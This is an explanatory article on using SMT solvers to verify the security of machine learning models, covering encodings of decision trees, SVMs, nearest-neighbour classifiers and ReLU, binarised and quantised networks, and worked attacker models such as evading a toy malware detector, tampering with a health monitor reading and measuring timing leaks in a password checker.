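# Verifying the security of machine learning systems with SMT solvers

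## What an SMT solver does and how it can answer a security question

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers, bit strings or other data and reports whether any values make it true. Engineers mostly use SMT solvers to find faults in software and hardware, but they can also use them to examine machine learning models. An analyst writes a formula that describes what the model computes, what an attacker can change and what counts as a successful attack. Any values that make the formula true describe an attack that the attacker could carry out. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the attack the analyst described is impossible.

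In *Derivation of Constraints from Machine Learning Models*, Falaschi, Palamidessi and Romanelli (2020) proposed this as a general method for several kinds of model and claimed that "the approach is correct, even though it may not be complete". In other words, a solver will sometimes fail to settle a question, but the analyst will then know that the question is open. It is hard to say how often a solver does settle the question for models that people actually use, and whether an answer about the formula also holds for the machine that runs the model.

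### Satisfiability, with and without a theory

In the simplest version of the problem, every variable is either true or false. For example, a formula might combine the conditions "p or q", "not p, or q", and "not q". The third condition requires q to be false. The first then requires p to be true and the second requires p to be false, so no choice meets all three and the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the third condition, the formula is satisfiable, because setting q to true meets the other two. Programs that decide such formulas are called SAT solvers. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, but a good solver rules out most of them without checking them individually.

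Machine learning models compute with numbers, which are awkward to describe with true-or-false variables. An SMT solver accepts formulas whose basic statements are about numbers or other data. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) explains that it does this by combining a SAT solver with specialised procedures for the data. The "theory" in "satisfiability modulo theories" fixes the meaning of the symbols. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a theory as a list of symbols paired with the class of interpretations those symbols may have. A formula is satisfiable in the theory if at least one of these interpretations makes it true. For the real numbers, "+" and "≤" have their usual meaning in every interpretation, and only the values of the variables can vary.

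Here is a small query over the real numbers:

x + y ≤ 3 and (x ≥ 2 or y ≥ 2)

The solver's answer is *sat*, with a solution such as x = 2, y = 0. Now change the "or" to "and":

x + y ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2

This time the answer is *unsat*, since the last two conditions add up to x + y ≥ 4. A SAT solver working alone would treat the three conditions in the second query as unrelated Boolean variables, A, B and C, and could set all three to true. The contradiction comes from arithmetic, which the theory supplies. The same formula can also have different answers under different theories. For example, x + x = 1 has a solution in the real numbers but none in the integers.

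Both queries are in *linear real arithmetic*, which consists of formulas built from sums of real variables with constant coefficients, comparisons and logical connectives. It excludes products of two variables, such as x · y. Much of the work on neural networks stays within this fragment for reasons related to decidability.

### A property of every input, and the search for an exception

Once training ends, the numbers inside a model are constants, and the model is a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input. This function is mathematically precise but not easy to understand. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate this with two tiny networks, each of which takes two numbers, passes them through three hidden units and returns one number. The first has only 0, 1 and −1 as weights and computes the larger of its two inputs exactly.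 The second has the same layout but weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and its output is close to the larger input only in some cases. It returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but calculating with the same weights for 100 and 0 gives 107.9.

Suppose the requirement was that, for all inputs between 0 and 100, the output lies within 1 of the larger input. This covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, so testing cannot check them all. The negation is that some pair of inputs between 0 and 100 gives an output that differs from the larger input by more than 1. An SMT solver can search for such a pair because it treats the free variables of a formula as unknowns to find values for. The pair (100, 0) is a solution, and a single solution is enough to refute the requirement. If there were none, the requirement would hold for every permitted input, including untested ones.

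Security properties fit the same mould. The best-studied one is robustness. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define local robustness as a statement that begins "for all": every input in a given region receives the same label. Their definition of an adversarial example begins "there exists": some input close to the original receives a different label from the network, although a person would label both alike. Write f for the classifier, x for the input from which the attacker starts, and ε for the perturbation bound, the most that the attacker may change each input feature. The property and the matching query are then:

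- Property: for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each feature, f(x′) = f(x).
- Query: is there an x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each feature, with f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

The survey's definition relies on a person's judgement, but no formula describes what a human being would call a picture. The query therefore uses the bound ε as a substitute, on the assumption that very small changes never alter what a person would see. Other properties need no such substitute. One of Bollig's examples is fairness in lending, which requires that two applicants who differ only in gender or ethnicity get the same decision. To check this, the solver searches for two applicants at once who match on everything else but get different decisions.

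With this set-up, the solver's three possible answers are usually read as follows. *Sat* means that the solver has found an attack. It also returns the attack's values, called the counterexample, which the analyst can run through the model to confirm the failure. *Unsat* means that no attack of the described kind exists, though one may exist for a larger ε or a different starting input. *Unknown* means that the solver reached no conclusion, either because it ran out of time or because its methods cannot handle the formula. An attack may still exist in the part of the search that the solver did not finish, so unknown is not a weaker form of unsat.

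This reading holds only when the query describes a successful attack. An analyst can also write a query that describes a failed one. In a privacy example from Falaschi and colleagues, the attacker knows everything about a person except one sensitive attribute, knows the model's output for that person, and wants to learn whether the attribute lies in some target set. The query is satisfiable if a value outside the set also fits the known facts. If the answer is unsat, no value outside the set fits, and the attacker has learned that the attribute lies in the set.

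### Sound, complete and decidable

How far an answer can be trusted depends on the solver. A solver is *sound* if it never gives a wrong sat or a wrong unsat. It is *complete* if it stops with sat or unsat on every query of the stated kind. Katz and colleagues use these terms in nearly the same sense for the simplex method, the standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, but their definition of completeness is slightly weaker. It requires only that some sequence of steps leads to an answer from any starting point. The program still needs suitable rules for choosing its steps to guarantee that it stops.

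Neither soundness nor completeness implies the other, as two hypothetical verifiers show. Verifier A runs the model on a thousand random permitted inputs. If one of them produces the failure, A returns sat and that input; otherwise it returns unknown. A is sound because it returns sat only when it has found a real failure and never returns unsat, but it is not complete because it can return unknown. Verifier B does the same runs but returns unsat where A returns unknown. B is complete because it always stops with a definite answer, but it is not sound. If one permitted input in a million causes the failure, a thousand random draws will miss every such input about 999 times out of 1,000, and each time B will report that a vulnerable model is secure.

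Many papers on neural networks use "sound" in a narrower sense, for a method whose "safe" verdict can be trusted. Such a method may still raise false alarms when the verifier works on a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the real one. If the simplified model cannot fail, neither can the real one, but the simplified model may fail in ways the real one cannot. Under the two-sided definition, a sat answer from such a method therefore counts only after someone has checked the solution on the real model.

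A class of formulas is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the right answer on every formula in it. Bollig proves that linear real arithmetic is decidable and shows how to translate statements about a ReLU network into it. ReLU is the function max(0, a), the most common non-linear step in the networks that researchers have verified so far. So a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is possible in principle, but it may not finish in a useful time. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for NP-complete problems is fast on every large case. A solver with a time limit can therefore return "unknown" on a formula from a decidable class.

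In these terms, Falaschi and colleagues claim that the method is sound and possibly incomplete. They argue that for the more complicated theories the solver may be unable to prove either satisfiability or unsatisfiability, but it should then return a warning, so the analyst does not form a false belief. This argument covers only the solver's treatment of the formula, and the formula itself may misdescribe the running model. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points to one known source of such errors, the gap between the verifier's exact real numbers and the network's rounded floating-point numbers.

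### What attack testing leaves open

Verifier A is a crude version of attack testing, the ordinary way of probing a model. A tester runs the model on inputs chosen to make it fail, usually with a method more sophisticated than random sampling. Better methods find more attacks, but a search that finds none may still have looked in the wrong places. For this reason, Huang and colleagues argue in their survey that attack techniques cannot by themselves certify a network.

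A network that performs well in tests can still make unsafe predictions, as an early case shows. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) trained a small network to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. All 141 training examples had positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they counted any prediction outside that range as unsafe. They estimated the network's accuracy by repeatedly retraining it with one example held back and predicting that example. The average error (a root mean square) was 0.024 metres and the worst was 0.123, which they considered very satisfactory for this kind of network. Even the worst error, added to the edge of the safe range, would put the prediction 0.473 metres from the centre. But their solver-based tool found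 joint angles for which a network with three hidden neurons predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The tightest range the tool could guarantee was 0.575 metres either way, about 64% wider than the one they wanted.

No amount of sampling could have produced the guarantee of 0.575 metres. Pulina and Tacchella note that statistical methods based on sampled inputs give at best a probabilistic assurance, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Testing still has the large advantage that it needs little more than the ability to run the model, so it works on networks far too big for a solver. In practice the two methods complement each other. If a test finds an attack in a second, there is no need to run the solver.

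### From a robot arm to a general method

The usual starting point for the subject is the 2010 robot-arm study, which the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls seminal. Its network used a smooth activation function, which Pulina and Tacchella replaced with a series of intervals, making them finer whenever a solution turned out to be a false alarm. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) applied the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 to image classifiers, some with a thousand classes. They made the search around a single image finite by dividing the possible changes into discrete steps. In 2017 Katz and colleagues built the ReLU function into the solver itself and proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools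 had handled a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The same year, Ehlers combined a SAT solver with linear programming and added support for MaxPool nodes, which pass on the largest of their inputs and are common in image recognition. All of this work concerned neural networks. In 2020 Falaschi and colleagues added formulas for decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes with flat boundaries) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which use the labels of the most similar stored examples). For neural networks, they referred to methods that others had published. They worked through attacks on a password checker and a health monitor on paper, but left experiments and the question of how hard the formulas are to solve to future work.

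## Writing the model as constraints

To check a model with an SMT solver, an analyst first has to write the model as a formula over the input x and the output y. The formula should be true exactly when y is what the model returns for x. Allowing outputs that the model doesn't return could cause false alarms, and leaving out outputs that it does return could hide real attacks. Most common kinds of model can be written exactly, though the formulas differ greatly in size and in the theory they need.

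### Decision trees and sums of trees

A decision tree runs a series of tests on the input's features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Falaschi and colleagues write one implication for each path from the root to a leaf. Suppose a tree first tests whether x1 < 0.4 and, if not, whether x2 < 0.7. It has three paths:

- x1 < 0.4 ⇒ label = harmless
- x1 ≥ 0.4 and x2 < 0.7 ⇒ label = malicious
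- x1 ≥ 0.4 and x2 ≥ 0.7 ⇒ label = harmless

Every input meets the conditions of exactly one path, so the formula always determines the label. The formula has one implication per leaf, and comparing features with constants requires only a small part of linear real arithmetic. In a deep tree, many paths begin with the same tests, and the formula repeats those tests for each path. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) avoids this repetition by giving each node a Boolean variable that is true exactly when the parent's variable is true and the condition on the connecting edge holds.

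In practice, people often use ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, encoded one with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves for the solver Z3. The model predicts from four features whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. An implication for every combination of leaves, one from each tree, could require about 10¹³⁷ formulas. Kumar instead turned each tree into a nested if-then-else expression and added the expressions together. A simplified version has two trees, where g is the depth of the groundwater in metres, p the strength of the shaking and ℓ the distance in kilometres to the nearest open edge, such as a riverbank:

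- h1 = if g < 2.5 then (if p < 0.42 then 0.3 else 0.5) else (if p < 0.42 then −0.1 else 0.05)
- h2 = if ℓ < 1.0 then 0.2 else −0.3

The model predicts sliding when the total is above zero. Engineers would not expect sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres down, so the query is g > 5 and h1 + h2 > 0. With g above 5, the first tree can return only −0.1 or 0.05. The second can return 0.2, so the total can be 0.25, and the solver returns sat with values such as g = 5.5, p = 0.45 and ℓ = 0.5. The full model had the same fault. It classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly, but Z3 found an input with groundwater at 5.001 metres for which the model predicted sliding.

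The formula for an ensemble grows with the total number of leaves and stays within linear real arithmetic, because the leaf values are constants. XGBoost, the library Kumar used, also adds a constant base score to the sum, which is easy to leave out of the formula because it is stored separately from the trees. If the two-tree model had a base score of −0.3, its highest total for deep groundwater would be −0.05, and the correct answer would be unsat. Kumar included the base score and confirmed that the real model gave the same score as the formula on every counterexample. An unsat answer can't be checked this way because it comes with no values.

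Some requirements compare two inputs, such as the rule that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Encoding such a requirement directly takes two copies of the model. Z3 took 480 seconds to prove this rule for an ensemble that Kumar had trained to obey it. But a sum of functions that never decrease cannot decrease either, so checking each of the 100 trees separately also proved the rule, and took 0.6 seconds in total. This shortcut cannot disprove the rule, because if one tree breaks it, the others may still make up for the drop.

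### Flat boundaries and nearest neighbours

For a linear support vector machine with two labels, Falaschi and colleagues write

w · X < a ⇒ label = 1, and w · X > a ⇒ label = 2,

where X is the input and training has fixed the weights w and the constant a. Each implication describes a half-space, all the points on one side of a flat boundary. With more labels and boundaries, the left-hand sides combine several such inequalities. Everything stays in linear real arithmetic because the products involve only one variable each. Support vector machines with curved boundaries need a richer theory.

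Neither implication covers a point exactly on the boundary, so the solver can give it whichever label makes the query true. The deployed program always returns one particular label there, and the analyst can match this behavior by changing "<" to "≤" or ">" to "≥".

A one-way implication can leave a much larger gap. In their health-monitor example, Falaschi and colleagues use the formula

Pulse > 160 − 0.5 · Age ⇒ Heart_alarm = on.

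This works for a query about missed alarms, because the alarm can be off only if the pulse is within the limit. But if the analyst asks whether the monitor ever raises a false alarm, the solver would report a fault that the real monitor may not have. A 40-year-old with a pulse of 60 and the alarm on satisfies the formula, since nothing in it requires the alarm to be off. Replacing "⇒" with "if and only if" fixes this.

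Nearest-neighbour classifiers give a new input the commonest label among the k closest stored examples. Their formulas compare distances, which at first seem to need squares of unknown values. For ordinary straight-line distance, the squares cancel. The input X is at least as close to a stored point v as to another stored point w when

|X − v|² ≤ |X − w|².

Multiplying out both sides gives

|X|² − 2v · X + |v|² ≤ |X|² − 2w · X + |w|².

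The term |X|² appears on both sides and drops out. Moving the remaining terms gives

2(w − v) · X ≤ |w|² − |v|².

Since v and w are known, this is a linear constraint on X. With k = 1 and 1,000 stored points, the whole classifier becomes 1,000 implications, each with 999 such inequalities on its left-hand side.

For larger k, Falaschi and colleagues write one formula for every set of k stored points. With 1,000 points and k = 5, the number of sets is

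(1000 · 999 · 998 · 997 · 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 × 10¹².

Each formula would contain 5 · 995 = 4,975 inequalities, so nobody could even write the encoding down. The model itself does not force this size on the analyst. For each stored point vᵢ, let Dᵢ = |vᵢ|² − 2vᵢ · X, which is the squared distance without the shared term |X|². Add a Boolean variable bᵢ for "this point is one of the five nearest" and a single number t as a cut-off:

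- if bᵢ is true, then Dᵢ ≤ t
- if bᵢ is false, then Dᵢ ≥ t
- exactly five of the bᵢ are true

This takes 2,000 implications and some counting constraints, including those that find the most common label among the chosen points. The formula may still be hard to solve, but it is small enough to write to a file. Either version needs a rule for ties, because otherwise the solver can pick whichever of several equally distant points satisfies the query.

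### ReLU networks and the small detector

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs h = max(0, a). Bollig encodes this exactly as a choice between two cases:

(a ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (a > 0 and h = a).

The formula for a whole network joins the formulas of its layers, and each layer refers to the previous layer's outputs by name. Bollig proves that the size of this formula is at most polynomial in the size of the network. Naming the intermediate values keeps it small. Without these names, the analyst would have to write the output in terms of the input, with a separate expression for every pattern of units switched on and off. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, need no new kind of constraint because they are weighted sums in which many weights are zero and others are shared.

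The *small detector* is an invented malware classifier that is simple enough to check by hand. It takes two features of a file, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = 2 · h1 + h2

It flags the file when the score y exceeds 0.5. For a malicious file with features (0.9, 0.6), h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0.3, so the score is 1.3 and the detector flags it. Here is the full encoding in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before its arguments:

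```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(declare-const a1 Real)
(declare-const a2 Real)
(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(declare-const flagged Bool)

; features lie between 0 and 1
(assert (and (<= 0 x1) (<= x1 1)))
(assert (and (<= 0 x2) (<= x2 1)))

; weighted sums
(assert (= a1 (- (+ x1 x2) 1)))
(assert (= a2 (- x1 x2)))

; the two ReLUs
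(assert (or (and (<= a1 0) (= h1 0))
            (and (> a1 0) (= h1 a1))))
(assert (or (and (<= a2 0) (= h2 0))
            (and (> a2 0) (= h2 a2))))

; score and decision
(assert (= y (+ (* 2 h1) h2)))
(assert (= flagged (> y 0.5)))
```

The first line selects linear real arithmetic without "for all" or "there exists", and the two "or" lines are the only places where the solver has to choose between cases. The formula is true for every possible file together with its correct score, and it doesn't describe an attack yet. Adding `(assert (= x1 0.9))` and `(assert (= x2 0.6))` leaves only one solution, with y = 1.3 and `flagged` true. Fixing the input is an easy way to catch mistakes in an encoding, because the analyst can compare the solver's output with the real model's. Kumar did a similar comparison for a second type of model on 20 test inputs, and the outputs agreed to within 10⁻¹².

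A network with several labels usually has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output. The formula for choosing label c is that output c is at least as large as every other output. As with nearest neighbours, a tie for the largest output satisfies the formula for more than one label unless the analyst adds a tie-breaking rule.

### Binarised and quantised networks

In a binarised network, nearly all the weights, and all the signals between layers, are +1 or −1 rather than real numbers, which saves memory on phones and other small devices. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* how to translate such a network exactly into a Boolean formula that a SAT solver can handle.

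Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, rescales it with constants fixed in training, and outputs +1 if the result is zero or more and −1 otherwise. In one of their examples, a unit with two inputs outputs +1 exactly when x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27 (rounded). The left side is always a whole number, so they can round the right side up to −1 without changing any output. They then replace each input with a Boolean variable, true for +1 and false for −1, and the condition becomes "x1 is true or x2 is false". In general, a unit outputs +1 exactly when at least a fixed number D of its inputs, some of them negated, are true.

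Narodytska and colleagues express "at least D" in Boolean logic with a sequential counter, which adds a variable for each statement of the form "at least j of the first i inputs are true" and clauses that link each statement to the one before. The counters make the formulas large, with an average of about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for a network that classified images of handwritten digits and had 500 units in its four internal blocks. These formulas were still easier to solve than the same problem written as inequalities over whole numbers. On 200 digit images with the smallest perturbation bound, the SAT solver settled 180 cases within five minutes each, while an integer programming solver settled 130.

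Quantised networks store each number as a whole number with a fixed count of bits, so their natural theory is bit-vectors, in which arithmetic works as it does in a processor. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) encodes them by multiplying every weight and bias by 2ᶠ, where f sets the precision, and dropping the fractional part. Multiplying a weight by a signal then gives a number that is too large by a factor of 2ᶠ, so the formula shifts the result f bits to the right before adding the bias. It then clamps the sum between zero and a fixed maximum. The bit-vectors must be wide enough for the largest intermediate value, or the solver will find false attacks that depend on overflow.

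The small detector shows why the encoding has to match the version in use. With f = 4, every number becomes a multiple of 1/16. A file with features (0.55, 0.03) scores 0.52 in the original detector, which flags it. In the quantised version, 0.55 becomes 8/16 and 0.03 becomes 0, so the file scores exactly 0.5 and the detector does not flag it. A proof about the original detector would not cover the quantised detector's result for this file. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports that earlier work with bit-vectors found that verification results for quantised networks can differ greatly from those for their real-valued and floating-point counterparts.

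An analyst can often shrink a bit-vector formula before running the solver. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proposes computing a rough range for each unit and deleting any case that the range rules out. In the small detector, for example, neither hidden unit can exceed 1. If the quantised version clamped values at 2, the clamp would never take effect and the analyst could leave it out. The range may be wider than necessary but must not be too narrow, because a deleted case might then contain an attack.

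### Sigmoid and softmax

Older networks often use smooth functions in place of ReLU. One is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Bollig writes "y is the sigmoid of z" as

y · (1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ.

The formula is short and exact, but it contains the exponential function and a product of two unknowns, so it lies outside linear real arithmetic. No one knows whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, presents the same difficulty because it divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

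Analysts can often remove these functions when they appear only at the end of a model. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label with the highest probability also has the highest score, and a query about labels can compare the scores directly. A sigmoid output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input exceeds zero. Kumar's ensemble outputs a probability, for example, but the formula only compares the sum of the trees' outputs with zero. This doesn't work when the sigmoid is in a hidden layer or when the query concerns the probabilities themselves, such as whether the probabilities of two labels ever come within 0.1 of each other. The analyst then needs either a solver that accepts exponentials or an approximation, such as the intervals that Pulina and Tacchella used for the robot arm.

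### Steps before the model

Deployed systems usually process raw data before passing it to a model. Suppose the small detector's x1 is the number of functions that a file imports from other programs, divided by 200 and capped at 1. The encoding above starts after this step, so the solver may return x1 = 0.6013, which no file can have because counts are whole numbers. A sat answer may then describe a file that cannot exist. An unsat answer is safer because it covers every value between 0 and 1, including those that real files produce. But if the programmers forgot the cap, a file with 400 imports would have x1 = 2, which the formula excludes, so a proof would not apply to that file.

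Missing steps can also change what the perturbation bound means. If the software divides a measurement by 0.1, a change of 0.01 in the measurement becomes a change of 0.1 in the feature. A proof that the model tolerates changes of up to 0.1 in the feature therefore covers changes of only up to 0.01 in the measurement.

Simple preprocessing steps are easy to write as constraints. Scaling takes one equation per feature, and capping a value takes two cases, like a ReLU. Narodytska and colleagues had to convert greyscale images to +1 and −1 before their binarised network could use them. They added the conversion to the network as two extra layers, so the bound on the attacker applied to the original grey levels. This reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other steps are much harder to write as constraints. For example, the code that opens a file and counts its imports is an ordinary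 program, often longer and more complicated than the model.

### Surrogate models

When the deployed model is too large or complicated to encode, or when the analyst can only observe its outputs, one option is to verify a simpler surrogate model instead. The surrogate can be encoded exactly, but the solver's answer applies to the surrogate and may not hold for the deployed model.

Falaschi and colleagues cite two published methods for neural networks. Both produce surrogates, which are formulas that stand in for the network but may disagree with it on some inputs. One method rounds each neuron's inputs and output to true or false. The other trains a second network alongside the first to produce formulas that explain the first network's decisions. Both were designed to make networks easier to understand.

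A rough version of the rounding method produces a false proof for the small detector. If both features can only be 0 or 1, the detector's score is 0 for (0, 0) and (0, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1). The Boolean rule is therefore "flag the file when x1 is true", which means x1 ≥ 0.5 when real features are rounded. Suppose an attacker can change each feature of the malicious file (0.9, 0.6) by up to 0.3. Since x1 cannot fall below 0.6, the rule always flags the file and the solver returns unsat. But the attacker can change the features to (0.6, 0.4), which the real detector scores at 0.2 and does not flag.

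Falaschi and colleagues also use a surrogate for a program that is not a machine learning model. Their password checker compares a guess with the password one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The analyst cannot see its code but can run it, record how long it takes and train a decision tree on the results. For a password of n bits, the ideal tree has n + 1 leaves, one for each place where the first mismatch can occur and one for success. But a tree can only learn behaviour that appears in the recorded runs. If the supplier had hidden a master password in the program and no test run used it, neither the tree nor the formula would include it.

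Sharma and colleagues' testing tool MLCheck trains a surrogate, either a decision tree or a small neural network, on the predictions of the model under test. It uses Z3 to search for a violation of the required property in the surrogate, then replays any counterexample on the real model. If the real model behaves differently, the tool adds that input and the real prediction to the training data, and it retrains the surrogate after collecting several of these.

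Their results also show that finding no violation with a surrogate is weak evidence that the model satisfies the property. In one experiment they trained digit classifiers on data containing "poisoned" images, which carried a small pattern and a false label, to make the classifiers give that label whenever the pattern appeared. MLCheck tested whether the pattern always worked, so a violation was an image that had the pattern but received a different label. With 10,000 poisoned images in the training data, MLCheck found a violation in every run when it used a neural network as the surrogate and in none when it used a decision tree.

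*SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) uses a similar loop to choose settings for hardware at Intel. The tool trains a model on measurements of a device, uses a solver to find good settings and then takes new measurements close to those settings, where the original data are usually sparse. The model needs to be accurate only where it affects the task. This suits a search for a good setting, because the solution shows where to measure next. An unsat answer does not identify a point to measure, so trusting it would require the model to be accurate across the whole region that the query covers.

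To carry an unsat answer over to the deployed system, the analyst needs a proof that connects the two models, such as a proof that they are equivalent. Narodytska and colleagues give a formula that encodes both networks with the same input and requires their outputs to differ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, any property of one network's outputs also holds for the other. This is useful when engineers compress a network they have already verified, but it requires an encoding of the deployed model, which the analyst often lacked to begin with.

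A surrogate that only approximates the real detector is enough if it passes by more than the largest possible difference between their scores. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than 0.1 anywhere in the region. If the solver proves that the surrogate always scores above 0.6 there, the real detector must always score above 0.5. The limit of 0.1 also needs a proof, since the largest difference seen in tests may not be the largest there is. Without that proof, the operator can deploy the surrogate itself and accept whatever accuracy it loses.

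## Writing the attacker and the goal as constraints

To turn a model's formula into a security query, the analyst adds constraints for what the attacker can change, knows and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly classifies attackers by their capabilities, knowledge and goals in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

### Changing an input to escape detection

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives it the wrong label. Take the malicious file (0.9, 0.6), which the small detector scores at 1.3 and flags. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, the analyst adds these lines to the detector's encoding:

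```
; what the attacker can change
(assert (and (<= 0.8 x1) (<= x1 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.5 x2) (<= x2 0.7)))

; what the attacker wants
(assert (not flagged))
```

The answer is unsat because the lowest score in this region is 0.9, at (0.8, 0.5). With a perturbation bound of 0.2, the attacker can reach (0.7, 0.4), which scores exactly 0.5 and escapes. An attack exists if and only if the bound is at least 0.2.

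The constraints don't describe what the attacker knows. The solver uses all of the detector's weights, so an unsat answer also applies to attackers who know less. A sat answer may describe an attack that an outsider would be unlikely to find.

A perturbation bound treats all directions of change alike, but real attackers often find some changes easier than others. Suppose again that x1 measures how many functions a file imports, and that the attacker can add imports but cannot remove any without breaking the program. The analyst then replaces the range for x1 with x1 ≥ 0.9 and can let x2 take any value. The solver still returns unsat, because the lowest possible score is now 0.8, at (0.9, 0.1).

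Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, argue that distances suit images but not cases such as loan applications, where an applicant might lie about being married. They describe the attacker with rewriting rules, each with a condition, a range of change and a cost, and they give the attacker a budget. In their example the budget is 10 and there are two rules:

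- if feature 1 is between 0 and 10, lower it by up to 1, at a cost of 5
- if feature 2 is between 5 and 10, raise it by up to 1, at a cost of 4

Their decision tree gives the input (6, 8) the label −1, but it would give +1 if feature 1 were 5 or less. Lowering feature 1 once turns the input into (5, 8) and changes the label to +1.

Calzavara and colleagues check such attackers with program analysis, but an SMT query can also encode the rules. The analyst makes a new copy of the features for each step and adds a constraint that each step either applies one rule or changes nothing. The lowest rule cost is 4, so a budget of 10 allows at most two rule applications, and two extra copies of the features are enough.

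### A tampered blood pressure reading

Falaschi and colleagues work through an attack on a health monitor that raises a diabetes alarm when a patient is overweight and has a blood pressure above 130. A woman counts as overweight if her weight in kilograms exceeds 0.85 × (height in centimetres − 100), and for men the factor is 0.90. Malware can shift the blood pressure reading by up to 20 in either direction, and the attacker wants to keep the alarm off. With R for the true blood pressure and B for the reading that reaches the monitor, they write the attacker as

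R − 20 ≤ B ≤ R + 20 and alarm = off.

Patient P1 is a woman of 80 kg and 165 cm. Her limit is 0.85 × 65 = 55.25 kg, so she is overweight and her alarm depends only on B. It stays off if B is at most 130, which the attacker can arrange whenever R is at most 150. But if R is 100, the alarm should be off anyway, and the solver may return that harmless case. Falaschi and colleagues point out that only solutions with R above 130 are breaches, so a real attack on P1 exists exactly when R is above 130 and at most 150. Their constraints omit this condition, so a sat answer is no evidence of an attack unless the analyst adds R > 130 to the query.

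Patient P2 is a man who weighs 75 kg and is 180 cm tall. By Falaschi and colleagues' formula, his weight limit is 0.90 × 80 = 72 kg, so he is overweight, and the attacker can suppress his alarm over the same range of R as P1's. They write that his low weight makes the attack impossible, an error a solver would have caught.

If P2 weighed 70 kg, he really would be safe, but the query would still be satisfiable. His alarm is off at every blood pressure, so R = 140 with the alarm off meets all the constraints. To exclude this case, the analyst has to write into the goal that the alarm ought to be on, which takes a second copy of the alarm rule:

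- at the true reading R, the rule turns the alarm on
- at the altered reading B, the rule leaves the alarm off
- R − 20 ≤ B ≤ R + 20

This query is unsatisfiable for the 70 kg man. For P1 and the real P2, it is satisfiable exactly when R is above 130 and at most 150.

Now suppose the attacker wants to cause false alarms, perhaps so that staff learn to ignore the monitor. The goal becomes R ≤ 130 and alarm = on. This rule is a one-way implication, like the one for the heart alarm, so the solver can return R = 100, B = 100 and alarm = on, a combination the real monitor would never produce. If the rule uses "if and only if" instead, the query is satisfiable for P1 exactly when R is above 110 and at most 130.

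As a countermeasure, Falaschi and colleagues propose lowering P1's threshold from 130 to 110. B is then above 110 whenever R is above 130, so the attacker can no longer suppress an alarm that P1 needs. They do not discuss how this affects false alarms. The table shows the true readings at which each kind of failure can happen to P1. Each range excludes its lower end and includes its upper end.

| Alarm threshold | Missed alarm, with the attacker | False alarm, without the attacker | False alarm, with the attacker |
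|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | none | 110 to 130 | 90 to 130 |
| 130 | 130 to 150 | none | 110 to 130 |
| 150 | 130 to 170 | none | none |

Preventing every missed alarm requires a threshold of at most 110, and preventing every false alarm requires one of at least 150, so no threshold does both. A sensor that is harder to tamper with would narrow the gap between these limits, but the gap closes only if the attacker cannot shift the reading at all.

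### Counting what a password checker reveals

A password checker always reveals something, if only that a guess was wrong, so Falaschi and colleagues count solutions to measure how much information it leaks.

The checker stops at the first wrong bit, so its running time reveals how many of the leading bits were right. A known defence, bucketing, makes the checker wait until the end of a fixed interval before it answers. If an interval, or bucket, covers h bits, a failure in it reveals only that at least one of those bits was wrong.

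The query encodes the attacker's knowledge that all the earlier bits were right and that the failure came in this bucket. One variable per bit records whether the guess matched the password. The query excludes only one of the 2ʰ patterns of matches and mismatches, the one in which every bit matches, so it has 2ʰ − 1 solutions.

An SMT solver normally returns one solution at a time. To count all solutions, the analyst adds a constraint that excludes the one just found, runs the solver again and repeats this until the solver returns unsat. For h = 4 this takes 16 runs. Falaschi and colleagues suggest a function from constraint programming that counts the values still possible for a variable. If each bit has its own variable, however, this function would usually return 2 for every variable, since each bit can still be right or wrong.

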